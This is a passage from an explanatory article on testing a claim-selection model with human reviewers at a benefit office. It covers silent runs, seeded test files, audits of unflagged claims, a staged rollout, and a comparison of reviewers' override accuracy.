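| The same, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Uncertain |
| How much notice is reasonable? | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Not acceptable |

In the second row, only 1% of the memos are defective, but the true rate could be as high as 3.11%. In the third row, two memos also cited sources that nobody could find. Review reduced the number of defects by 97% for termination clauses but only 65% for notice periods, so the firm couldn't have applied one catch rate to both. These results would justify using the tool for termination clauses under normal conditions, but not after a change to the model or database. They wouldn't show that the developer's test predicts quality at the firm, because the firm tried only one system.

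Reynolds accepts that existing theories of measurement can accommodate these points, and offers the list as a practical way to apply them. Comparing the five items can show that two studies don't match, but finding out that reviewers catch one model's errors less often than another's requires knowledge of the work.

### A test plan for a claims office

Suppose a benefit office receives 10,000 claims a month, as in the earlier example, and has 20 reviewers. The office uses rules to select claims for review, but is considering a model that would select them instead and show reviewers a score. The model would flag 1,350 claims a month and miss 100 incorrect ones. Reading a file takes 20 minutes, and checking one against outside evidence, such as by calling an employer, takes an hour. The office keeps the model and cut-off unchanged during the tests so that all the results apply to the same system.

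It begins with a two-month silent run, in which the model scores every claim but nobody sees the scores. This shows how many files reviewers would receive, whether live data arrive intact, and where the model disagrees with current decisions. The office can also put realistic errors into copies of these claims and count how many would cross the cut-off. The silent run takes little staff time, but it delays any benefit from the model by two months and can't show how reviewers will respond to the scores.

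Next, the office gives reviewers copies of closed files for which it knows the right answer. It might use 300 sound claims that the model flags because of a planted error, such as a stranger's job added to the claimant's record, and 150 incorrect claims that the model flags correctly. The office can then measure how often reviewers clear wrong flags and how often they overturn correct ones, the two rates that determine whether review improves accuracy. If reviewers clear 180 of the 300 sound claims, the catch rate for wrong flags is 60%, with a margin of error of about six points. The exercise takes 150 hours. The office needs to prepare answers for reviewers who want to phone an employer, or the test will underestimate what they can find out. Reviewers should know that some files are tests, but not which ones, and the office must make sure that no test file triggers a real letter or stops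 a payment.

Neither step measures how many incorrect claims the model misses in live use. To estimate this, the office checks 300 randomly chosen unflagged claims a month against outside evidence and keeps paying the claimants during the checks. Over six months, it would expect to find about 21 incorrect claims among 1,800. Allowing for chance, that would mean the model misses between 60 and 155 a month. The checks take 300 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time employees, and inconvenience many honest people.

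The office then introduces the tool in stages over four six-week periods. Four reviewers have it throughout and four never have it. Six gain it in pairs at the start of the second, third and fourth periods, and the other six lose it in pairs at the same times. Each reviewer is responsible for 500 randomly assigned claims a month, and either the model or the old rules select which of them to review. The office can check a random sample of all these claims, including the unopened ones, to compare the final decisions under each process and see whether the difference changes with practice.

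This is the most informative step and the hardest to run. The office has to operate two processes for six months and assign claimants to them at random. Decisions by the same reviewer also tend to be alike, which reduces the effective sample size. If m is the number of claims per reviewer and r is the correlation between decisions by the same reviewer, the effective sample size is the number of claims divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 500 claims per reviewer and a correlation of 0.02, 10,000 claims provide only as much information as about 900 independent ones. The office could detect a large improvement or a serious failure, but probably not a difference of one percentage point.

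Throughout the trial and after launch, the office logs every override and checks whether a sample of them was right. It also has to check cases where the reviewer agreed with the model, because accepting a wrong flag is an error too. Two reviewers with the same override rate can have very different results:

| Per 100 flags, 30 of them wrong | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 20 | 20 |
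| Overrides that were right | 18 | 8 |
| Overrides that were wrong | 2 | 12 |
| Wrong flags accepted | 12 | 22 |
| Right final decisions | 86 | 66 |

Without review, 70 of the 100 flags would be right, so reviewer A improves the decisions and reviewer B makes them worse. A senior colleague could produce figures like these by rechecking 100 overrides and 100 agreements a month without seeing the score or the first decision. This takes 200 hours. Managers should treat wrong agreements in the log as seriously as wrong overrides, so that reviewers have no reason to defer to the model.
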